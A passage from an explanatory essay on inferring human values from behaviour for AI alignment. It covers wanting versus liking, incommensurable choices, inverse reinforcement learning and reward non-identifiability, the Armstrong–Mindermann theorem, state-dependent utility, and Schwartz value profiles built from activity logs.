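All these accounts rely on what people think about their own desires, but psychologists have found a more basic division. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on Kent Berridge's work separating "wanting", which is close to craving, from "liking", which is close to enjoying a taste. The two have distinct neural processes, and researchers can suppress one without affecting the other. Rats normally dislike very salty water and avoid it. When deprived of salt, they start to want the water before they have tasted it again and found that they now enjoy it.

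A person's actions can also fail to match either what they choose or what they value. Sotala describes a task in which children point to one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds who understand the rule still often point to the tray with five treats, so they get the tray with two. An observer who recorded only which tray each child received would conclude that many of them prefer fewer treats.

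Sotala tentatively suggests that liking is a better guide than wanting to the values that matter to people, because wanting without liking resembles compulsion. That fits Maya's videos if she watches the last 40 minutes with no pleasure. To find out, one would have to ask her at random moments how much she was enjoying herself, since a log would look the same whether she spent the 70 minutes delighted or scrolling restlessly. But people can also value things they don't enjoy. Maya may report little enjoyment throughout a dull Sunday with her father and still defend spending the day that way. Sotala's full definition allows for this because it attaches the good feeling to a concept, and Maya may feel warmly about being a good daughter during an afternoon that bores her.

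### Hard choices

Some choices show no ranking at all, even when the person is informed, calm and free. The philosopher Ruth Chang has long argued that two options can be neither better nor worse than each other nor exactly equal. Suppose that Maya, years ago, had to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a teacher:

1. Having thought hard, she judged neither career better than the other.
2. If the careers had been exactly equal, any small improvement to one would have made it the better choice.
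3. But when the law firm added a little to its salary, she still judged neither better.
4. So the careers were not exactly equal.

A utility function cannot represent her position. Write *L* for law, *L*⁺ for law with the higher salary and *T* for teaching. Since neither career is better, a single scale has to give them the same number, and then the raise decides the matter:

$$U(L)=U(T)\ \text{ and }\ U(L^{+})>U(L)\quad\Rightarrow\quad U(L^{+})>U(T)$$

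Chang says that such options are "on a par". Other philosophers say that they cannot be compared, or that it is vague which is better. One objection is that one career was better and Maya did not know which. Chang replies with cases where ignorance is less plausible, such as whether a cup of coffee tastes better to you than a cup of tea. You may know both tastes perfectly well, find neither better, and still find neither better after someone slightly improves the tea. People can be unsure of their own tastes, so this reply does not rule out the objection, but it makes it harder to believe that ignorance explains every case.

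Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these cases preferential gaps. Their example is a person who can stay poor in a democracy or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people had such gaps. One remedy is to give each option several scores instead of one. If law scores 8 for pay and 4 for meaning, and teaching scores 5 and 7, neither is better on both scores. Raising law's pay score to 8.1 makes law better than it was, but still not better than teaching. The drawback is that requiring an option to be better on both scores leaves too much open, since even an enormous salary would not make law the better choice here.

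Maya had to pick something. If she chose law, her log records law, as it would if she had thought teaching a terrible idea. Chang adds that a person facing a hard choice can commit herself to an option and so give herself a reason to favour it. If Maya did this, she came to value law partly *because* she chose it, and an observer who treats her choice as evidence of what she valued beforehand has the order wrong.

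### Preference as a stand-in for value

Many designers of AI systems learn a reward function from people's choices and treat it as a record of their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, and that nobody can tell how it extends to a new case without them. Maya might buy cheap eggs because she is thrifty, because she doesn't care about eggs, or because money is short this month. If she is thrifty, we can expect her to buy cheap shoes too, but her indifference to eggs would give us no reason to expect anything about shoes.

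Sotala gives a legal example of the same problem. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, a literal reading would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners lost little they cared about, but recognising this required knowing why they had wanted control of the air.

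As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as cost, honesty or beauty. She then weighs the results against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally she acts, which is the only stage an observer sees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models might help with the first stage, because these models have learned from human writing how people use words such as "helpful". This is a suggestion for research, and the models would supply the common meaning of "helpful" more readily than Maya's own.

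They still see a use for preferences in some settings. A reward function is compact and can work well in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. For a general assistant, they would replace the user's preferences with the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected should agree on. Those standards are themselves value claims, so the designer has a better premise but still has to defend it. Edelman and Zhi-Xuan have since worked together on what *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls "thick models of value".

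In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) answered a fixed list of questions about each of 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 82 per cent of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9 per cent based values on principles. Although 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 90 per cent treated them as measurable.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Two readers judged each paper, and they agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined value. Their kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22, although kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same. On preferences versus principles, they agreed 86 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. The sample is a bigger limitation. Smart and colleagues collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited any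 of four influential papers on training models with human feedback, so they were bound to find many methods based on preferences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, found that definitions of "value alignment" were also diverse and often shallow, which suggests that the vagueness is not limited to one sample.

A researcher can do careful work without a theory of value by stating exactly what she measured. Smart and colleagues quote a good example from the OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The team wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, not to human values more broadly.

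### Instructions compared with behaviour

A user can also tell an assistant what she wants. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, now treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change on 29 October 2026, says that models also need to understand intentions and values for situations the instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer.

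There are good reasons to rank instructions above behaviour. An instruction is like Anscombe's shopping list because its author means other people to act on it. Unlike the log, it can name an option that does not exist yet ("take the bus again as soon as it runs") or rule out something the speaker does every night. But saying something takes little effort. Maya may ask for free-range eggs because that is what nice people ask for, then change her mind at the till. Instructions also share some faults with choices, since people can give them in haste, on false beliefs or to please somebody else.

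Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, hold that neither what people say nor what they do is automatically the better evidence of their preferences. Someone may say that relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job, or believe that life is priceless and forget to wear a seatbelt. To get around the faults of everyday choices, the researchers wrote short stories of whole lives and asked about 3,000 Americans which of two they would prefer for themselves. This offers people choices that daily life never does, but the choices are hypothetical and have no consequences for them. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time, not much more than the 50 per cent expected by chance, so even a very good estimate of what most people prefer would be a poor guide to Maya's preferences.

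The hard case is an instruction that conflicts with what the person would endorse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's passage on this. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations its users did not foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as her decision not to send it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance where there is a real conflict.

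Maya might tell her assistant on Sunday afternoon to stop the videos at ten, then tell it on Monday at ten to play another. Monday's instruction is more recent, but Frankfurt, Watson and Lewis would all give Sunday's more weight as evidence of what she values, provided that she meant it and nobody had shamed her into it. An assistant that followed the Spec's advice on the angry email would remind her of what she said on Sunday, then play the video if she still wanted it.

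## Why one record of choices fits many sets of values

Maya's log covers a few habits over six weeks, and even a longer log would not settle what she values. Suppose her assistant had a complete and accurate log of everything she does and everything she would do in any other situation. The assistant could then predict her perfectly, but many incompatible accounts of her values would still fit the log equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

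### How inverse reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. But for many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, it is hard to write down a suitable reward. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who already does the task. A typical method has five steps:

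1. List the situations the person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next situation.
2. Choose a rationality model.
3. Guess a reward for every action in every situation.
4. Work out how a person with those rewards would act.
5. Compare the result with the log, adjust the rewards, and repeat until the two match.

Economists developed nearly the same method independently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both fields often assume that people choose better actions more often, according to this formula:

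$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *Q(s, a)* is the value of that action to her, counting the immediate reward and what she can expect later. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their values. Maya drove to work on 26 of 30 days, so driving is worth ln(26/4), or about 1.87, more to her than not driving. The formula gives only this difference, so she may enjoy both ways of getting to work or hate both.

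The two fields sometimes interpret the formula differently. An economist would say that on the other four days Maya had reasons nobody else could see, such as a lift from a colleague. Some machine-learning researchers would treat those days as mistakes. Both interpretations fit the log equally well.

### Rewards that fit a rational person

Even if Maya acts rationally, many different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose on Sundays she either stays at home, which is worth 0 to her, or drives to her father's house. On one account, the drive is worth −2 and the afternoon with him is worth 10. On another, setting off is worth 8 and the afternoon is worth 0, perhaps because she only wants to feel that she has made the effort. The trip is worth 8 in total on both accounts, so both predict that she goes.

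There is a general recipe for building such rivals. Take any reward *r* and any function *h* that assigns a number to each situation, and define a new reward:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The discount factor β reduces the weight of later rewards, and *p* is the chance of each next situation *s′*. In the example, β is 1 and *h* is 10 at her father's house and 0 at home. The reward for setting off then changes from −2 to −2 + 10 = 8, and the reward for the afternoon changes from 10 to 10 − 10 = 0. The recipe later subtracts whatever it added on arrival, so it never changes which action is best.

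Recent papers make this limit more precise but do not remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to such a function *h*, even for an observer who knows β and all the probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of situations and actions, and adds that rewards can vary freely in situations the person never reaches. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a single formula for every reward that fits a given pattern of behaviour, and narrows the set by assuming that the reward has a simple structure.

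An observer can easily find one member of the set by making each action's reward the logarithm of its probability, which always gives a perfect fit. Driving would get −0.14 and not driving −2.01. This reward relabels whatever Maya does most as what she values most.

Economists usually choose one reward from the set by fixing the value of some action in advance. For example, researchers studying readers of serialised fiction assumed that giving up on a story is worth exactly 0. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that such a rule selects a unique reward, but it may not be the true one. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

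Observing the person in different circumstances works better. If a flood closes the road and Maya knows she would have to turn back, the Maya who values the afternoon stays at home, because she would lose 2 by setting off and gain nothing, while the Maya who values setting off still goes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof from 2021 that two sufficiently different environments can determine a rational person's rewards up to a constant. However, somebody has to arrange the second environment or wait for it, and the proof does not apply if Maya's choices systematically depart from her values.

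### An agent with three buttons

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, describes a simple agent in the blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. The agent, H, can press buttons B(0) and B(1), while an outsider controls a button X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn and switches to the other button whenever the outsider presses X. It shuts off after a fixed number of turns. This is a complete description of H.

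Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. H then presses B(0) six times and B(1) four times. Armstrong offers three rewards that H might have:

| Reward | H's score | What pressing X would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| R(0): a point for each press of B(0) | 6 | Coercive brain surgery |
| R(1): a point for each press of B(1) | 4 | Release from annoying social obligations |
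| R(2): a point for pressing B(0) after an even number of presses of X, or B(1) after an odd number | 10 | A change in which button H enjoys |

H gets the highest possible score only under R(2), but this is evidence for R(2) only if H is fully rational. Under R(0), the outsider interfered with H, and under R(1), H was not free until the outsider stepped in.

Several readers of the post replied that H has no values. One compared it with a retractable pen, which also changes what it does when someone presses a button, and another said that even a thermostat is more complex. They are probably right about H. Armstrong answers that H is only an example, and that many human values that people haven't examined much are like H, because they are swayed by influences that may or may not matter. Suppose Maya reads a novel every evening until her phone buzzes at nine, and then watches videos. The buzz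 might tempt her away from what she values, free her from a book she thinks she ought to finish, or just mark the hour when she starts to prefer videos. Maya has values, unlike the pen, so it matters which of these is true.

### A rationality model for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn the example into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call a rationality model a planner, *p*. It takes a reward *R* and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. An observer can see at most the person's actual policy, π, so a pair (*p*, *R*) fits the evidence whenever *p(R)* = π.

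The theorem is that *every* reward belongs to some pair that fits. The proof is very short: let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward it is given. Behaviour therefore places no limit on the reward until someone limits the planner. These three pairs all fit the fact that Maya buys the cheapest eggs:

| Rationality model | Reward | What would serve Maya |
|---|---|---|
| She always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for the cheapest eggs, 0 for any others | The cheapest eggs |
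| She always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for the cheapest eggs, 0 for any others | Any other eggs |
| She follows her policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | It makes no difference |

These pairs are absurd, but the same trick also works on a sensible one. For any planner *p*, define its opposite by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

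Suppose the sensible account of Maya's behaviour is that she loves her father's company but sometimes forgets to ring him. The opposite account, that she can't stand his company but nearly always fails to avoid it, fits the same behaviour.

Closing the road would not distinguish the rational Maya from her mirror image, a perfectly anti-rational Maya who hates the afternoons and enjoys the drive. The anti-rational Maya would visit when the road is open, since that is the worst thing she can do by her own values. When it is closed, the worst thing she can do is miss a pleasant drive, so she stays at home, just as the rational Maya does. No set of environments can separate the two, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what Maya would do in every environment.

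Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result about regret, which is how far an outcome falls short of the best one possible. It shows that whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward is at least half of the worst possible regret. An assistant that cannot rule out any reward therefore cannot rule out regret that large.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is slightly misleading, because the theorem is about how hard it is to discover a fact, namely what Maya values. It fits planners better, since calling one of Maya's choices a mistake often requires a standard of good reasoning, and people disagree about such standards. In an experiment they cite, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

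### Why the simplest pair need not be the right one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
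2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs.
3. So the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be.
4. A sensible pair also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.
5. So the sensible pair is more complex, and a preference for simplicity counts against it.

The first three steps are a proof, provided the programming language is reasonable. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but they would have to know already which pair was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the fourth step and support it with research on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of one shopper would have to include how strongly the digits affect her and why the effect seems larger for chocolate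 than for wine.

The case against simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. The program for a mirror image differs from the program for the sensible pair by little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them, even if both are very simple. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

Looking inside a person's head might show which of several possible sets of values led to a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a full house at poker. Only a very unlikely hand would beat hers, but her opponent Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will. The rewards in these two explanations are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, one could read her code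 to see whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but only after establishing that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. Nobody yet knows how to read a human brain this way.

### The umbrella

Alice is rational on both accounts. They differ in what she believes about Bob's hand as well as in what she wants, and the two differences cancel out. The same thing can happen with something as ordinary as an umbrella:

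| | Chance of rain | Utility of carrying it in rain | Utility of carrying it when dry | Chance × utility, rain | Chance × utility, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.5 | +10 | −4 | 5 | −2 |
| Tom | 0.2 | +25 | −2.5 | 5 | −2 |

Iris thinks rain is fairly likely and moderately minds getting wet, while Tom thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. If leaving the umbrella at home has a utility of 0, carrying it has an expected utility of 3 for each of them, so both take it.

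More choices won't separate them if Tom's other utilities follow the same pattern, being 2.5 times Iris's in rain and 0.625 times hers in dry weather. For example, if a raincoat is worth 6 to Iris in rain and −1 when dry, it is worth 15 and −0.625 to Tom, and its expected utility is 2.5 for both. In general, one can replace the probabilities *p* with any others *q*, as long as none of them is zero, and adjust the utilities to compensate:

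$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s)\right]$$

Winsberg's claim that observers cannot untangle values from beliefs has this equation behind it.

The difference matters when someone else supplies better information. Suppose an assistant has a reliable forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella is now worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 by Iris's utilities, so the assistant should tell her to leave it at home. It is still worth 3 by Tom's, so the assistant should tell him to take it. An assistant that knew only their past choices could not know to advise them differently.

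### What Savage's theorem assumes

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to solve this problem. He proved that if a person's choices obey certain axioms, one can describe her as maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability for each event. Many economists and philosophers took this to mean that choices reveal beliefs.

Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that Savage's axioms require a person to rank prizes in the same order in every state, so someone who prefers €10 to €5 when it is dry must also prefer it when it rains. But the axioms do not require €10 to be worth *as much* in both states, so they allow Tom's multipliers, which leave every ranking unchanged. The probability is unique only if we also assume that utility does not depend on the state at all, which we cannot test by observing choices.

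Betting does not solve this problem. Suppose Iris and Tom are each indifferent between winning €10 if it rains and winning €10 if it stays dry. Iris may put the chance of rain at 0.5 and find the money equally useful in either case, while Tom may put it at 0.2 and find the money four times as useful on a wet day, when he needs a taxi.

Economists have known about this for decades. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler gave axioms within Savage's framework for utilities that vary with events. These axioms don't determine the probabilities, and the paper then proposes an economic reason for selecting one set of probabilities. In *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021), utility can vary with the chosen act as well as with the state, which allows infinitely many more descriptions of the same choices.

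An observer could also assume a person's values and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that treated winning the game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0, which let the researchers infer what servers believed about their chances when serving in different directions. This assumption is reasonable in tennis, where the rules determine who has won, but Maya's Sundays have no such rules.

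### Adding assumptions about mistakes

Researchers usually respond to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by specifying how people make mistakes. Many assume that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If Maya watches videos every night against her better judgement, a researcher who allows only for random mistakes will conclude that she values videos highly. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future. With such a model, they could attribute Maya's viewing to temptation.

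Both explanations can fit the log equally well, and then the log cannot choose between them. Let pair 1 say that Maya values the videos and pair 2 that she gives in to temptation. By Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{pair 1} \mid \text{log})}{P(\text{pair 2} \mid \text{log})} = \frac{P(\text{log} \mid \text{pair 1})}{P(\text{log} \mid \text{pair 2})} \times \frac{P(\text{pair 1})}{P(\text{pair 2})}$$

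If the two pairs make the log equally probable, the middle fraction is 1. An observer who thought temptation twice as likely as enjoyment before reading the log should still think so after reading it, however long it is.

The values we infer from a person's behaviour therefore depend on what we assume about their mistakes, and someone has to defend that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's desires quite successfully, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that did not come from observation alone. For example, nobody seriously considers that Maya might be perfectly anti-rational. A designer can use such common sense too, but should write it down, because a false assumption about mistakes can lead a system to act badly with great confidence.

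One reader of Armstrong's post proposed a weaker assumption, that people learn from repetition. Someone who knows nothing about food is offered a cupcake and a cricket many times. At first they eat the cricket and cry, but by the fiftieth time they reliably eat the cupcake and smile. We would naturally conclude that they prefer the cupcake. The assumption works well for food, but people also repeat things more and more when they are forming a compulsion, so it would lead us to misread Maya's evenings if they are a compulsion.

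### Feelings, statements and stated beliefs

A person's feelings can help separate enjoyment from temptation. In another post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong considers a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. He sometimes eats bacon, but he is sad when he gains weight, ashamed of his lack of discipline, and occasionally takes steps to keep himself away from bacon. An AI could infer that he has both values, but only "given the right normative assumptions". For instance, it has to assume that his shame reflects something he cares about and not just what his friends would say.

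Inferring people's values from what they say about themselves requires a similar assumption. Speech and tears are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. In the mirror image, Maya sincerely says the opposite of what she values. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is far easier to defend than a detailed theory of Maya's biases. It is worth accepting for most purposes, except when haste or social pressure distorts an instruction.

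Asking also works for beliefs. If Tom says that he thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent, an assistant can work out his utilities from his choices. Economists who want to rely only on choices see this as a drawback. Baccelli quotes one who accepts the drawback and describes true probability as something people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". The solution proposed in an earlier paper, *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017), also needs preferences that extend beyond choices. The designer of an assistant doesn't have to rely only on choices and can ask people what they believe, although they may be poor at putting numbers on their beliefs.

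Choices alone can reveal beliefs in some special cases. Suppose Maya thinks the chance of a burglary is 0.1 if she locks the back door and 0.3 if she doesn't. A rival account would multiply her probability of a burglary by some number *x* and her probability of no burglary by *y*, and change her utilities to compensate. Its probabilities have to add up to 1 in both cases:

$$0.1x + 0.9y = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3x + 0.7y = 1$$

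The only solution is *x* = *y* = 1, so the rival account is the same as the original. Iris cannot influence the rain, so her case gives only one equation, 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 1. It has infinitely many solutions, including *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 1.6, which turn her probabilities into Tom's.

The burglary calculation assumes that locking the door costs Maya no effort and that she would mind a burglary equally whether or not she had locked it. Baccelli shows that similar reasoning can work for people who do not maximise expected utility, even if they have no influence over events. A very cautious person, for example, may judge each option by the worst of several probabilities she considers possible. But then the numbers an observer recovers may mix her beliefs with her caution. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* identifies probabilities in a richer model, where people choose actions and place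 bets after making observations, but few choice logs would contain such bets.

### Inferring values from other values

A more recent proposal relies on the connections between a person's values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people care about many things they never get to act on. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would certainly mind finding one there. His argument runs roughly as follows:

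1. People value many things because they expect them to bring about other things they value.
2. So someone who knows a person's more basic values and her beliefs can work out many of her other values.
3. An AI could do the same, and could therefore predict values that the person has never shown in her behaviour.

He supports the first premise with research in neuroscience and with everyday experience. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

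Miriam, for example, wants a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid the flu. If flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent, then being vaccinated is worth −5 − (−20) = 15. A record that contained only a reward for being vaccinated would leave out her reason, so it could not be used to infer that she might also want to avoid a colleague with a cough.

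This is a good answer to de Font-Reaulx's question of how to extend a partial list of values, but it does less to solve underdetermination. He gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and has misread the label. An AI that knows Ben hates anchovies can infer a mistake, but it must first have learned that he hates them. Inferring from Miriam's vaccination that she fears flu also requires assuming that she acts sensibly on her beliefs, and an employer's rule could explain the vaccination just as well.

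The connections also can't explain the most basic values. They can explain why nearly everyone dislikes scorpions, but not how much Maya would give up for her father. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about values that depend on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless and would otherwise stop.

### Predicting Maya and helping her

Every pair that fits the complete log gives the same forecast of what Maya will do, so the forecast doesn't depend on which pair is true. A system can also skip values and learn directly which actions follow which situations, as a robot does when engineers train it to imitate an expert. Real logs are incomplete, so forecasts can still be wrong, but more data can improve them.

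Forecasts are less reliable in new circumstances. Two rewards that predict the same choices on every ordinary Sunday may predict different ones when the road floods. Rawat and Rust report that some of these forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the recorded choices, so researchers can make them without knowing the true reward.

Judgements about what is good for people have no such protection. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Economists inferred drivers' preferences from their behaviour under that tax and simulated alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise more revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. If Denmark made the change, officials could check the revenue and the emissions. To check the claim about citizens' welfare, they would have to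 know whether drivers' purchases reflected what was good for them. If many buyers underestimate what they will spend on petrol, the same purchases would support a different conclusion about their welfare.

Maya's assistant is in the same position. It can predict that she will open the video app at nine, but that prediction doesn't determine whether it should queue the next video or remind her of the novel.

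## Systems that infer a person's values from logs, and how accurate they are

A person's values can't be determined from a log alone, but several research groups have added assumptions, built value profiles from logs and then asked the people whether the profiles were right. Their results matter more now that people connect their accounts to software that acts for them. OpenAI's Dots, a personal agent released in 2026, can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). An agent with that much access has to decide many things its user never mentioned, such as which eggs to buy or how warmly to answer her father.

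### The Schwartz values and their questionnaire

Most of these studies use a list of values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He treats values as goals that apply across many situations and that people rank differently. His original list has ten:

| Value | What a person who ranks it highly cares about |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
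| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Power | Control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety, for herself and for society |
| Conformity | Obeying rules and not upsetting others |
| Tradition | Keeping up customs |
| Benevolence | The welfare of family and friends |
| Universalism | Equality, tolerance and nature |

The values form a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is also next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, and people who rank one highly tend to rank the other highly. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, it is hard to seek novelty and follow custom in the same act. The later list of nineteen values mostly splits the original ten. It divides universalism into concern for equality, care for nature and tolerance, and adds humility and "face", which is concern for one's public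 image.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values with short descriptions of people, such as someone who finds it important to care for nature. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The version for nineteen values has 57 descriptions, three for each value. Because some people give high ratings to everything, researchers usually subtract a respondent's average rating from their score for each value. If Maya gives 5, 6 and 6 to the descriptions about caring for family and friends, and her average over all 57 is 4.2, her adjusted score for caring is 5.67 − 4.2 = 1.47. This shows that caring ranks high among her own values, but not whether she cares more than her brother does.

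### From a log to a profile

Most systems that infer values from a log follow five steps. They collect a record, divide it into episodes, infer something about the person from each episode, combine the results into a profile, and use the profile. With Maya's log, a system might treat each shopping trip as an episode, rate how much it expresses each Schwartz value, average the ratings over six weeks, and give the averages to her assistant.

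Each step affects the result. A system that captures purchases will miss the Sunday visits unless Maya buys petrol on the way. The inference step also needs a rationality model, which a language model supplies in recent systems. Nobody writes down the rationality model's assumptions, which come from what the language model has learned about why people do things, so researchers mostly have to judge them by their results.

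### Asking people what they are doing

A direct way to connect acts with values is to interrupt people and ask. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, did this with 374 people in Poland. A phone app prompted the participants seven times a day for a week. Each time, they wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether they had chosen to do it, then rated how important each of nine values had been to them at the time. The participants reported 13,873 acts.

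Participants described 4,254 of their acts, about 31 per cent, as imposed on them by other people or by circumstances. Only the freely chosen acts reproduced the circular structure that Schwartz's theory predicts, which is a good reason to leave imposed acts out of a value profile. But logs seldom show which acts were imposed. If Maya drives to work only because the city has cut her bus, her 26 drives are imposed, but they look like free choices in the log. The values that mattered to people in the moment also differed substantially from their general priorities, which suggests that a single act depends more on the situation than on how a person ranks her values overall.

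A second study, *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), measured how strongly those general priorities correlate with particular acts. It asked 703 people how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, and gave them the 57 portraits about two weeks later. Most of the correlations were weak. Two of the highest were 0.37, between valuing tradition and following religious programmes on radio or television, and 0.32, between valuing freedom of thought and buying books. Giving money to charity had a correlation of 0.05 with concern for equality and justice, and −0.01 with caring for family and friends. So an observer could infer almost nothing from Maya's monthly gift to flood relief about how highly she ranks either value.

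Combining several acts gave stronger correlations. For each value, the researchers added up the ten acts most strongly correlated with it, and these totals correlated with the value at 0.25 to 0.45, with a mean of 0.32. These figures are too high because the researchers chose the ten acts and tested them on the same people. Even if none of the 209 acts had any real connection with a value, the best ten would have correlations of about 0.09 with it by luck in a sample of this size, and their total could reach about 0.28 if the acts were also unrelated to one another. Everyday acts do overlap, so luck would produce a lower figure than that. Still, the 0.25 for tolerance is weak evidence, while the 0.45 for tradition and for freedom of thought is well above what luck would produce.

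Correlations can also be weak when values and acts are strongly connected, but in different ways for different people. One person may volunteer to help strangers and another to impress an employer, and in a large sample the two tendencies can cancel out. The list of acts also included few things that people do at work or for friends and family, where achievement and caring would mostly appear.

In both studies, people reported their own acts. A device log avoids faulty memory and flattering answers, but it contains less about motives. Kalimeri and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors*, tried to predict all three from people's phone use and web browsing. They predicted demographics more accurately than moral outlook or values. We should expect this if age, work and family affect phone use more than values do.

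### How Value Faces works

Chat messages reveal more about people's values than lists of websites do because people explain themselves to one another. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, built a system that infers values from people's existing chats on services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. Eighteen people with a median age of 19.5 contributed 79 chat logs, each from a conversation with one person or group.

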